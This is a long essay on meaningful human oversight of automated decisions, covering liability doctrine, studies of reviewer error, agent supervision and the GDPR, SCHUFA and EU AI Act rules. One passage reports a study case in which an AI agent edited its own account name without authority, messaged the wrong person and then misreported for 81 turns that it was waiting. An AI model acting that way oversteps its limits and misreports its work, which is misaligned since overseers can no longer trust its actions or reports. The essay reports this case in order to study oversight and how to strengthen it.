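One of their examples casts doubt on the first part of this argument. They classify the fire alarm at Notre-Dame Cathedral as an endpoint action because a human had to decide whether to call the fire brigade. In April 2019 the system detected a fire and sent a short message that did not give its exact location. The employee on duty, working unsupervised on his third day, sent a guard to look, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not pick up. More than half an hour passed before anybody called the fire brigade. The late call is easy to identify, but it is much harder to decide how far the delay was due to the vague message, the lack of training, the guard's mistake or the French practice of never connecting alarms directly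 to the fire brigade.

A single final act shows only who acted last. If an officer sees a low score for the woman recorded as sixteen and selects "refuse", the bank's records will name the officer. But the woman would have got her loan if the officer had selected "grant", and probably also if the clerk had typed the date correctly, so both of them helped to cause the refusal. The records also don't show whether the officer would have refused without the low score. The entanglement that Chiodo and colleagues find in long exchanges can therefore also occur within one person's reasoning, without being recorded.

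A log of a long exchange allows engineers to run experiments. Suppose the software asked the officer about the tax records and the officer typed "unclear". If the software always gives the same result for the same inputs, engineers can restore the case and substitute "typing error". The software might then drop the age rule and ask about the gap in the applicant's employment. Nobody knows how the officer would have answered, because the question never came up. This is an instance of the problem that Chiodo and colleagues describe, but the engineers can try every plausible answer. If they all lead to a loan, the word "unclear" caused the refusal. If only some do, the cause remains uncertain, and the investigator has to judge what the officer would probably have said.

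To make this possible, the bank would have to keep the input data, the exact screens the officer saw, her answers and the version of the software. If the software's replies are partly random, engineers would also have to rerun it many times to estimate how often a different answer from the officer changes the result.

A log cannot show what the officer would have decided without the machine. The bank could find out by having her record a provisional decision before she sees the score. If she switches from "grant" to "refuse" after seeing it, the software probably changed her mind. If she writes "refuse" both times, she was not simply copying the software. This would distinguish a careful officer who always agrees with the software from one who rubber-stamps its output, although both have a causal share of 0. It would also take more of her time, and a hurried officer could be as careless with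 the first decision as with the second.

Agreement between two judgements is also weaker evidence than it seems if both rest on the same data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping information from an AI system as if it were independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the system is weak, that person would do better without the advice. A loan officer who reads the mistyped date of birth, provisionally refuses the loan and then sees that the software also refused it may feel more certain, although both decisions relied on the same error.

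The trade-off is therefore avoidable in at least some cases. A longer exchange adds possible causes of an error, and testing them costs money. But an investigator with a complete log and software that engineers can rerun may attribute the error more reliably than one who has only a record of who made the final click.

### Causation when nobody can prove it

Some cases will remain unprovable, and for these Chiodo and colleagues look to English asbestos law. A claimant must normally show, on the balance of probabilities, that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Douer and Meyer point out that this makes compensation all or nothing. A claimant who proves a 51 per cent probability recovers in full, while one who proves 49 per cent gets nothing.

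This test did not work for mesothelioma, a fatal disease caused by inhaling asbestos. Many victims had worked for several employers who wrongfully exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure had caused the disease, so no single employer was more likely than not to have caused it. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception and held that it was enough for an employer's breach of duty to have *materially increased the risk*.

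The House of Lords considered how much such an employer should pay in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had been exposed to asbestos while working for two companies, and again through his own carelessness when he was self-employed. One of the companies was insolvent. Lord Hoffmann held that the exception still applied, because the source of the other exposures did not affect whether the remaining company had increased the risk. The judges decided by four to one that each employer was liable only for its own share, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. In Chiodo and colleagues' example, an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure time pays 30 per cent of the damages.

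This left victims to bear the loss when an employer had gone out of business. In a case the judges heard with Mr Barker's, two insolvent companies accounted for 83 per cent of the exposure period, so the family could recover only about 17 per cent if the courts went by time alone. Law Gazette's *Damages* (2006) reported that claimants' solicitors and unions described their clients as "deserted by the law". Parliament responded with the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a mesothelioma victim recover full damages from one responsible employer, who can then claim contributions from the others.

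Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could hold liable anyone who materially increased the risk of a failure in an involved interaction. This might include a company that overworked its reviewers or trained its software on badly biased data. They want to stop the reviewer from becoming a scapegoat for everyone else.

The comparison is weakest where the possible causes differ in kind. In *Wilsher* (1988), a doctor negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, which can cause an eye disease, but the baby also had four other conditions that might have caused it. The House of Lords refused to treat the increased risk as sufficient proof of causation. Lord Rodger later explained in *Fairchild* that, for increased risk to suffice, the other possible cause must usually work in substantially the same way as the defendant's. A typing error, an age rule and an exhausted officer look more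 like the five possible causes in *Wilsher* than like successive doses of asbestos.

These contributions also have no common unit. A court can compare employers by how long each exposed the worker, but it cannot add a programming mistake to an hour of inattention. Douer and Meyer's share does not supply the unit, because it measures influence on outcomes in general rather than the risk of a wrongful one. A court that used it to divide damages would assign none to an officer who approved everything without looking.

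The asbestos exception also depends on a gap in scientific knowledge that the claimant could do nothing about. With software, the gap may exist only because the company kept no log. It would be odd to reduce that company's liability to a proportion because of uncertainty it created.

The comparison works better if the contributors did the same thing. Suppose two firms type in dates of birth for the bank, both are careless, and no record shows which of them handled the woman's application. Their errors cause harm in the same way, so a court could divide the damages in proportion to the number of records each entered. But this is a record-keeping problem between two groups of people, and has little to do with involved interaction.

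The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. Its 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), treats the ordinary test of causation as adequate for many AI cases. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce envisages experts testing what caused an output by trying different scenarios. Where such evidence fails, the taskforce sees no reason why courts could not apply the *Fairchild* exception. The statement does not bind courts, however, and in *Barker* Lord Hoffmann recalled that the judges in *Fairchild* had worried that the exception might displace the ordinary test.

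The statement also discusses another doctrine, *material contribution to damage*, which suits many mixed decisions better. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it applies when several wrongdoers contributed to one harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that together push a river's pollution over a threshold. But if neither plant could have done so alone, each satisfies the "but for" test. The doctrine is needed when there are three plants and any two would have been enough. For example, a bank's software might refuse a loan after two adverse marks, when a clerk, an officer and an automated check have each wrongly entered one. All three contributed, but the bank would still have refused the loan if any one of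 the marks had been missing.

Neither doctrine makes a reviewer liable unless she breached a legal duty. If she did, the amount she owes depends on the rule for dividing the damages. Under *Barker* she would owe only her own proportion, and the applicant would lose whatever the other contributors could not pay. A rule like the one in the Compensation Act would protect the applicant from this loss by letting the applicant claim the full amount from the reviewer, who would then have to pursue the bank and the software company for their shares.

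## How well human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss a machine's errors, mostly by giving people advice that contains known errors and counting how many they correct. Reviewers miss many errors and sometimes add their own, but the results vary with the task and with what information the reviewer has that the machine lacks.

### Five places where review can fail

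Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop set-ups into five categories, running from the purely technical to the purely social.

| What fails | Example at the bank | Set-up most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The software trusts a mistyped date of birth | Trivial monitoring, because the reviewer may have no means of looking closer |
| The workflow | The officer must confirm three hundred letters a day | Trivial monitoring, which can hide the problem, and endpoint action, if the one decision comes too late or too fast |
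| The interface | The screen shows only a name and a score | Endpoint action, because a single screen has to support the whole decision |
| The person | The officer is tired, trusts the software too much or dares not stop it | Trivial monitoring, because the role is so passive |
| Outside circumstances | A law or a target makes careful review impossible | None in particular |

Close interaction between people and software creates its own risks, such as confusion over who does what, or software that adapts to its user in unintended ways.

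The categories grew out of ethics advice that one of the paper's authors gave to more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and out of longer workshops at three other companies. The developers understood technical faults well, but tended to call everything else "human error" and regard it as the customer's problem. Chiodo and colleagues divided these other failures into four categories and compared the result with published research on accidents and automation. The list is useful to designers deciding what to check, but it doesn't show how common each failure is, because nobody counted incidents to produce it.

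When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the detectors worked, and the half-hour delay arose in the response to them. Chiodo and colleagues describe the alert as a short message that did not give the fire's location, but a New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that it did, in a form that was almost impossible to decipher. The alert named a zone, "Attic Nave Sacristy", then gave the code ZDA-110-3-15-1 for one of more than 160 detectors and manual alarms, and only then indicated the cathedral's attic. The new employee reading it had started at seven that morning and was on a second shift because his replacement had not turned up.

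Church officials say that the employee at the screen passed on only the name of the zone, while his employer insists that he reported the location properly, so it is still disputed whether he or the guard made the decisive mistake. Either way, the unreadable code was a failure of the interface, and the double shift was a failure of the workflow. The French practice of not connecting alarms to the fire brigade, which Chiodo and colleagues count as an outside circumstance, is meant to prevent false call-outs. That evening, the human check delayed the response to a correct alarm, a kind of error that people seldom mention when they promise human oversight.

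### Experiments up to 2024

Reviewers can do harm even when they don't simply approve whatever the machine produces. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw a short profile of the pupil and chose between a statistical model's prediction and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the prediction they received, while others could change it.

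Letting people change the algorithm's predictions made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose it, but slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants adjusted 63 per cent of the predictions. They adjusted the worst quarter less often than the rest (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent) and by smaller amounts.

This is a hard test because participants had no information that the model lacked and never learned whether they were right. A prediction may be badly wrong because the pupil was unusual in a way the profile did not show, and no one could have known that from reading the profile. The loan officer is in the same position if her screen shows only what the software used.

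Reviewers' accuracy also depends on whether they judge a case before or after seeing the machine's assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged from witness statements how likely it was that each of three defendants was guilty. A supposed AI system gave assessments that were right for the first two defendants and wrong for the third. Of the participants who judged the third case before seeing the wrong assessment, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

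Making reviewers commit themselves first did not significantly improve their final answers when the assessment was wrong, although the result above seems to favour it. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, 43 per cent of them were right, against 34 per cent of those who saw the assessment at the outset. Making the bank's officer record a provisional decision before she sees the score might therefore not improve her final decisions. Seeing the assessment first helped in the other two cases, where it was right. Of the participants who saw it first, 63 per cent judged both cases correctly, against 35 per cent of those who judged first.

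Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the machine's wrong assessment. Another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements pointed clearly one way, so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. The experiment does not show what unsure participants would decide if they had to choose between only two options.

The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest, but do not prove, that officials defer too much, because the first covers all the system's ratings and the second covers only the high ones.

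### Prejudice in single cases and bias across many

Some reviewers tend to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Chiodo and colleagues, call *selective adherence*. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from Green and Chen, whose participants deferred more to a risk score when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Such a reviewer's override rate would look healthy because she corrects some of the machine's errors, but she misses the ones that affect people who already face prejudice.

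Even an unprejudiced reviewer may be unable to see bias in the software. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which many people did not detect systematic bias in a hiring algorithm's output. Suppose that the bank's software wrongly refuses 4 per cent of applicants from one district and 2 per cent from everywhere else. An officer who handles fifty applicants from that district in a week will come across about two wrong refusals instead of one, and neither will look different from an ordinary mistake. To find the pattern, somebody has to compare totals over months, which an officer who works through individual files never does.

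### Experiments reported in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly tested specialists. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched to the AI system's side 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments with advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. These counts depend partly on how much wrong advice the researchers supplied, so they do not show that such advice would do net harm in a hospital.

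*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring what a loan officer does. Researchers planted errors in the output of a system in which three AI agents assess videos of teaching, then had experts check it. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives but only 40 per cent of the false negatives, which fits the common-sense expectation that people find it easier to challenge something on the screen than to notice something missing from it.

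In medicine, adding a doctor to a strong AI system has not reliably produced better results than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a test for AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. In an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports that the researcher Alex Moehring got similarly disappointing results when he gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers.

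The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If the officer must file a report only when she overrides the software, overriding it takes the same kind of extra effort.

### Where review helped, and Green's argument

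The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied staff at a working child-welfare hotline who screened calls with the help of a risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score on calls where the one displayed was wrong, although overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They were experienced and knew things about the calls that the score did not reflect.

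*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that clinical experts marking up medical notes found more of the relevant items, on average, when software offered suggestions. The experts caught some of the software's errors but took less initiative. If developers then train the software on those notes, the experts' passivity may look like confirmation that the software was right.

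The 41 oversight policies that Green surveyed rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. In the 2022 version of the survey, Green concluded from experimental evidence that people cannot do this reliably, and that their interventions often make decisions less accurate or less fair. Green therefore objects that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

Later evidence gives the objection some support. Sele and Chugunova's participants were more willing to use an algorithm when they could correct it, but their corrections made the results worse. The start-ups that Chiodo and colleagues advised also had high hopes for human oversight, which gave them a false sense of security about their products.

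One reply is that many of the experiments tested the wrong people under the wrong conditions. Sele and Chugunova say that the accuracy of corrections may depend on the reviewer's expertise and information, and the hotline staff had plenty of both. But expertise cannot be the whole answer, since the doctors in Everett's trial were experts and still did not clearly add anything to what the AI achieved alone. The hotline staff had independent information as well as expertise. Another reply is that most of these experiments concern gates rather than switches.

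Neither reply justifies the policies that Green criticised. Both show that review can work under particular conditions, but the policies mostly require a human reviewer without requiring those conditions. An agency that wants to rely on its reviewers still has to show that they catch errors in its own cases.

### Seventy-two seconds per file

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors may still increase the total if she also overturns correct outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer checks 400 files and the software gets 2 per cent of them, or eight, wrong. She fixes four of these errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 392 correct outputs, which adds about 20 new ones. The bank then makes about 24 wrong decisions, compared with eight without her.

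In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and *a* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *a*

If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the officer catches half of its errors, she improves overall accuracy only if she wrongly changes less than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs. If she wrongly changes 5 per cent of them, she helps only when the software is wrong in more than 9 per cent of cases. At the rates in *EduPanel*, that threshold would be about 19 per cent if every objection led to a changed decision. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore becomes less useful as the software improves.

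Counting errors treats them as equally bad, which they may not be. The officer in the example fixes four errors and adds about 20, so her work is worthwhile if the average error she fixes does about five times as much harm as the average error she adds. That could easily be true of a weapons operator who sometimes stops a wrongful attack but more often holds fire unnecessarily. At the bank, it depends on who bears the loss. If the officer turns wrong refusals into loans but also grants some loans that the software rightly refused, applicants gain while the bank takes on more bad debts.

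The officer would do better with fewer files. Suppose the software flags 40 doubtful cases, which contain six of its eight errors. She now has 12 minutes for each, enough to ring the applicant. If she fixes five of the six errors and wrongly overturns two of the 34 correct outputs, the bank ends the day with five wrong decisions instead of eight. But this depends on the software identifying the doubtful cases, and it would probably not have flagged the woman recorded as sixteen, because it treated her recorded age as reliable.

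Reviewers also become less attentive when problems are rare. In April 2025 two men brought firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past an AI-powered scanner. The first explanation was human error in the follow-up manual search. It later emerged that the scanner had flagged the men for a further check, but nobody had passed a metal detector over them. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and may have stopped trusting a scanner that kept flagging harmless people.

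### When the machine takes many actions

Supervising an AI agent is much more work than the officer's task, because an agent can take hundreds of steps in a single task. Users already tire of approval prompts, and proper supervision would take far more than reading those. Mitchell and colleagues list what a conscientious supervisor would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and messages to other agents, all of which appear faster than a person can review them. They report that experienced programmers resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who rely on agents for long periods may also lose the skills they need to check them.

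A prompt to approve a single step may not reveal an earlier mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents and trace the errors. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the mistake would therefore occur at about step 18 and the failure would become visible at about step 85. A user asked to approve step 60 would see an action that may be sensible if the earlier steps were right.

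In 72 per cent of the failed runs in the study, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A human supervisor with time to read the record might have done better, but the study did not test this. It also covered only failures, so it does not show how often successful runs contain similar warnings.

One of its examples shows how a limit set in advance can prevent an error. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user might have approved each message without noticing anything odd. The task gave the agent no authority to edit user accounts, so software that enforced this limit would have blocked the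 first wrong action without asking anybody. Restoring the agent to an earlier state is a weaker remedy because it does not undo changes outside the agent. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose deciding beforehand how much freedom an agent should have for each kind of action. The agent could carry out low-risk actions by itself, but would need a person to confirm medium-risk ones on the basis of clearly presented evidence, and independent verification for high-risk ones. The rules would sit outside the AI model, so that the model could propose an action but not authorise it. At the bank, an agent might be free to look up tax records, need an officer's approval to correct a date of birth, and be unable to send a refusal until a separate check had confirmed the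 applicant's age.

Baum and Laux's anticipatory switch makes better use of a person's attention than three hundred prompts. It also moves the difficult judgement to whoever writes the rules. If that person classes a harmful action as low-risk, no reviewer will see it.

### How to test whether oversight works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, people recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In *synergy*, people rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone.

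An organisation can test handover with an unannounced drill. A drill at Notre-Dame before the 2019 fire might have revealed that a new employee could not turn the code on his screen into directions. The drill has to include common problems, such as an employee working a double shift or a manager who does not answer the phone.

The bank could test how well the officer catches errors by slipping files with known mistakes into her queue, as in *EduPanel*, counting how many she catches and holding back the resulting letters. It would also have to count the correct outputs she overturns, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted mistakes should resemble the real ones, because if they are all glaring, the catch rate will overstate how well she detects real errors.

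To test for synergy, the bank has to compare the final decisions with those the software and the officer would each have made alone. How often she overrides the software is a poor substitute, since Sele and Chugunova's participants changed most of the predictions and made them worse. The comparison is harder in lending because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could have a second team thoroughly investigate a random sample of refusals, which would at least uncover factual errors such as a wrong date of birth.

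All three tests examine single decisions, so they would not reveal that the software treats one district worse than another. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a layer of *systemic* oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They also add a *compliance* layer to enforce legal and contractual duties.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes auditing whether person and machine fail on the same cases. The paper is about doctors who use AI as a second reader, but the same principle applies to a bank. Suppose the bank's software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and an officer, working alone, in 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases. If she errs on half of the cases that the software gets wrong, both will be wrong in 1 per cent, five times as many, although neither has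 become less accurate. If the software's error comes from a mistyped date, for example, the bank would gain more by showing her the applicant's photograph than by hiring a second officer to look at the same date.

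## When data protection law and the EU AI Act require a human

A bank is unlikely to pay for tests of its loan officers unless a law gives it a reason to. Two European laws are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, so involving a person is one way to avoid the restriction. The EU AI Act makes oversight a duty in itself, requiring companies that make or use certain high-risk AI systems to put capable people in a position to oversee them.

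### When a decision is "solely automated"

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the restriction dates back to at least 1978, when a French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess human behaviour, and a 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions.

The current rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not, since few people have a right to one, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

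It is harder to determine how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The officer who confirms three hundred letters a day fails this test because she cannot grant a loan and her screen shows only a name and a score. The officer who reads the file, calls the applicant and decides for herself passes it. An officer who could do all this but follows the score every time without opening the file also fails, since the guidelines treat routinely applying a computer's result as solely automated. The legal test therefore depends partly on what the reviewer does, whereas the types that Chiodo and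 colleagues define depend on what the program allows her to do.

Uber drivers have relied on the rule in court more than once. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's limited involvement little more than symbolic.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

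Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). But a review that begins only after a driver has lost access to the app does not show that a person made the original decision. At most, it is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires for fully automated decisions.

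### The exceptions and the person who comes in afterwards

A decision may be fully automated only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to justify a fully automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if an officer takes a meaningful part before the decision is made.

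This has an odd result for the woman recorded as sixteen. If the software refuses her by itself, she can demand that a person review her case, and she can tell that person her real age. But if an officer studies her file conscientiously and misses the mistake, Article 22 gives her no right to another review, so the bank would escape a duty to her by improving its review process.

Other rights help her somewhat. She can require the bank to correct her date of birth whether or not a human made the decision, but the bank does not then have to reconsider the loan. Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, borrowers can ask for a human explanation and review whenever automated processing is part of assessing their creditworthiness. The directive does not cover mortgages, so it would not help her if she needed one to buy the flat.

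The GDPR's preamble also states that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. A preamble is not binding by itself, but the bank's records showed the thirty-four-year-old applicant as a child, so the bank had a reason to pass the application to a person, who might have noticed the error.

If the software did decide alone, the woman has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and a formula would not be enough. If it wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh its interests against the customer's.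 Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

The Court also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result. If the bank told the woman that it would have considered her application had she been eighteen, she would discover the typing error at once.

### What the Court of Justice decided in SCHUFA

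SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payments, and sells these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

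The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the applicant's protection. If the lender alone made the decision, it owed the applicant an explanation but usually could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but owed no explanation. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Calculating the score counted as automated processing because it was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. The score also affected applicants significantly, since the Wiesbaden court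 had found that a poor one led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court added that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone objects.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA would be in breach of the GDPR if no exception applied. Whether one applied depended on a provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that provision, but the Court of Justice left the question to that court, because in a preliminary ruling it interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case. Chiodo and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the Court found SCHUFA in violation of the GDPR.

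The same paper treats the bank as the human in SCHUFA's set-up and concludes that this human had reverted to trivial monitoring. The Court did not classify the bank's role this way or examine what its employees could see or change. It held that SCHUFA had already made the automated decision before any of them was involved. Chiodo and colleagues also suggest that, before the ruling, any active reviewer was thought to keep a decision outside Article 22. But the data protection authorities had said six years earlier that a token reviewer was not enough.

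These corrections affect the paper's recommended remedy, that SCHUFA's software should have sent the bank several real queries during the calculation. This might have kept the score from being purely automated. Under the judgment, a simpler solution is for lenders to give the score less weight. But SCHUFA cannot make them do so and may not know how they use the score, so its legal position depends on how independently the lenders' staff think.

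A lender would also need evidence that its staff use their own judgement, such as provisional decisions they recorded before seeing the score, because even a careful officer may agree with every score.

### The British replacement for Article 22

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

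The larger change is that British law now requires most of the human's work after the decision instead of before it. A British bank may let software refuse loans by itself without showing that a contract requires it, that a statute authorises it or that the applicant consented. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. For all significant decisions that software takes alone, Article 22C requires the bank to inform applicants and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

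This puts a heavy burden on the applicant. The woman recorded as sixteen gets a human review only if she reads the notice, understands that she can object, and does so before somebody else buys the flat. Green complains that many people lack the means or knowledge to use such rights, and that applies here too, although the duty to inform them should help.

Article 22A does not define "meaningful". In guidance written under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, expects a reviewer to weigh up and interpret a recommendation before applying it, and to have the authority to go against it. Chiodo and colleagues take this to describe an endpoint action. The guidance rules out an officer who can only stop the letter. But it also rules out an officer who can choose freely but never thinks about the choice, even though her set-up is also an endpoint action.

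Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A British government could therefore write types of set-up into law without a new act of Parliament.

California's rules, whose duties apply from January 2027, spell out the reviewer's task. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose reviewers don't meet all three requirements has to follow the state's rules on automated decisions.

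### The proposed changes to the EU's version

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new wording would have presented solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of prohibited with exceptions.

It would also have settled when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Under the Commission's explanatory text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human was able to decide. That would rule out an argument applicants can make now, that a bank never needs to automate a loan decision because an officer could always make it. Banks that already find human review too expensive would then have little difficulty using the exception.

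The Council, which represents the member states, amended the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The explanatory text of a later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), starts from people's right not to be subject to automated decisions, but appears to keep the Commission's view that a decision can be automated even when a human is available.

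The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. The position is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission. Until that process ends, the existing Article 22 stays in force and any part of the proposed wording can change.

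### What the AI Act requires of the provider

Under the GDPR, a company can do without a human reviewer if it qualifies for an exception. The AI Act, however, requires human oversight of every high-risk system, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a program containing nothing but the bank's age rule. It does cover a score that software has learned from old loans.

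Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops or markets the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the product or specify what the deployer, the organisation that uses it, has to do. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

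| What Article 14 must enable the reviewer to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that the software never checks dates of birth |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes wrong scores that earlier officers accepted |
| Interpret the output correctly | Her screen shows that the age rule, and not the repayment record, led to the refusal |
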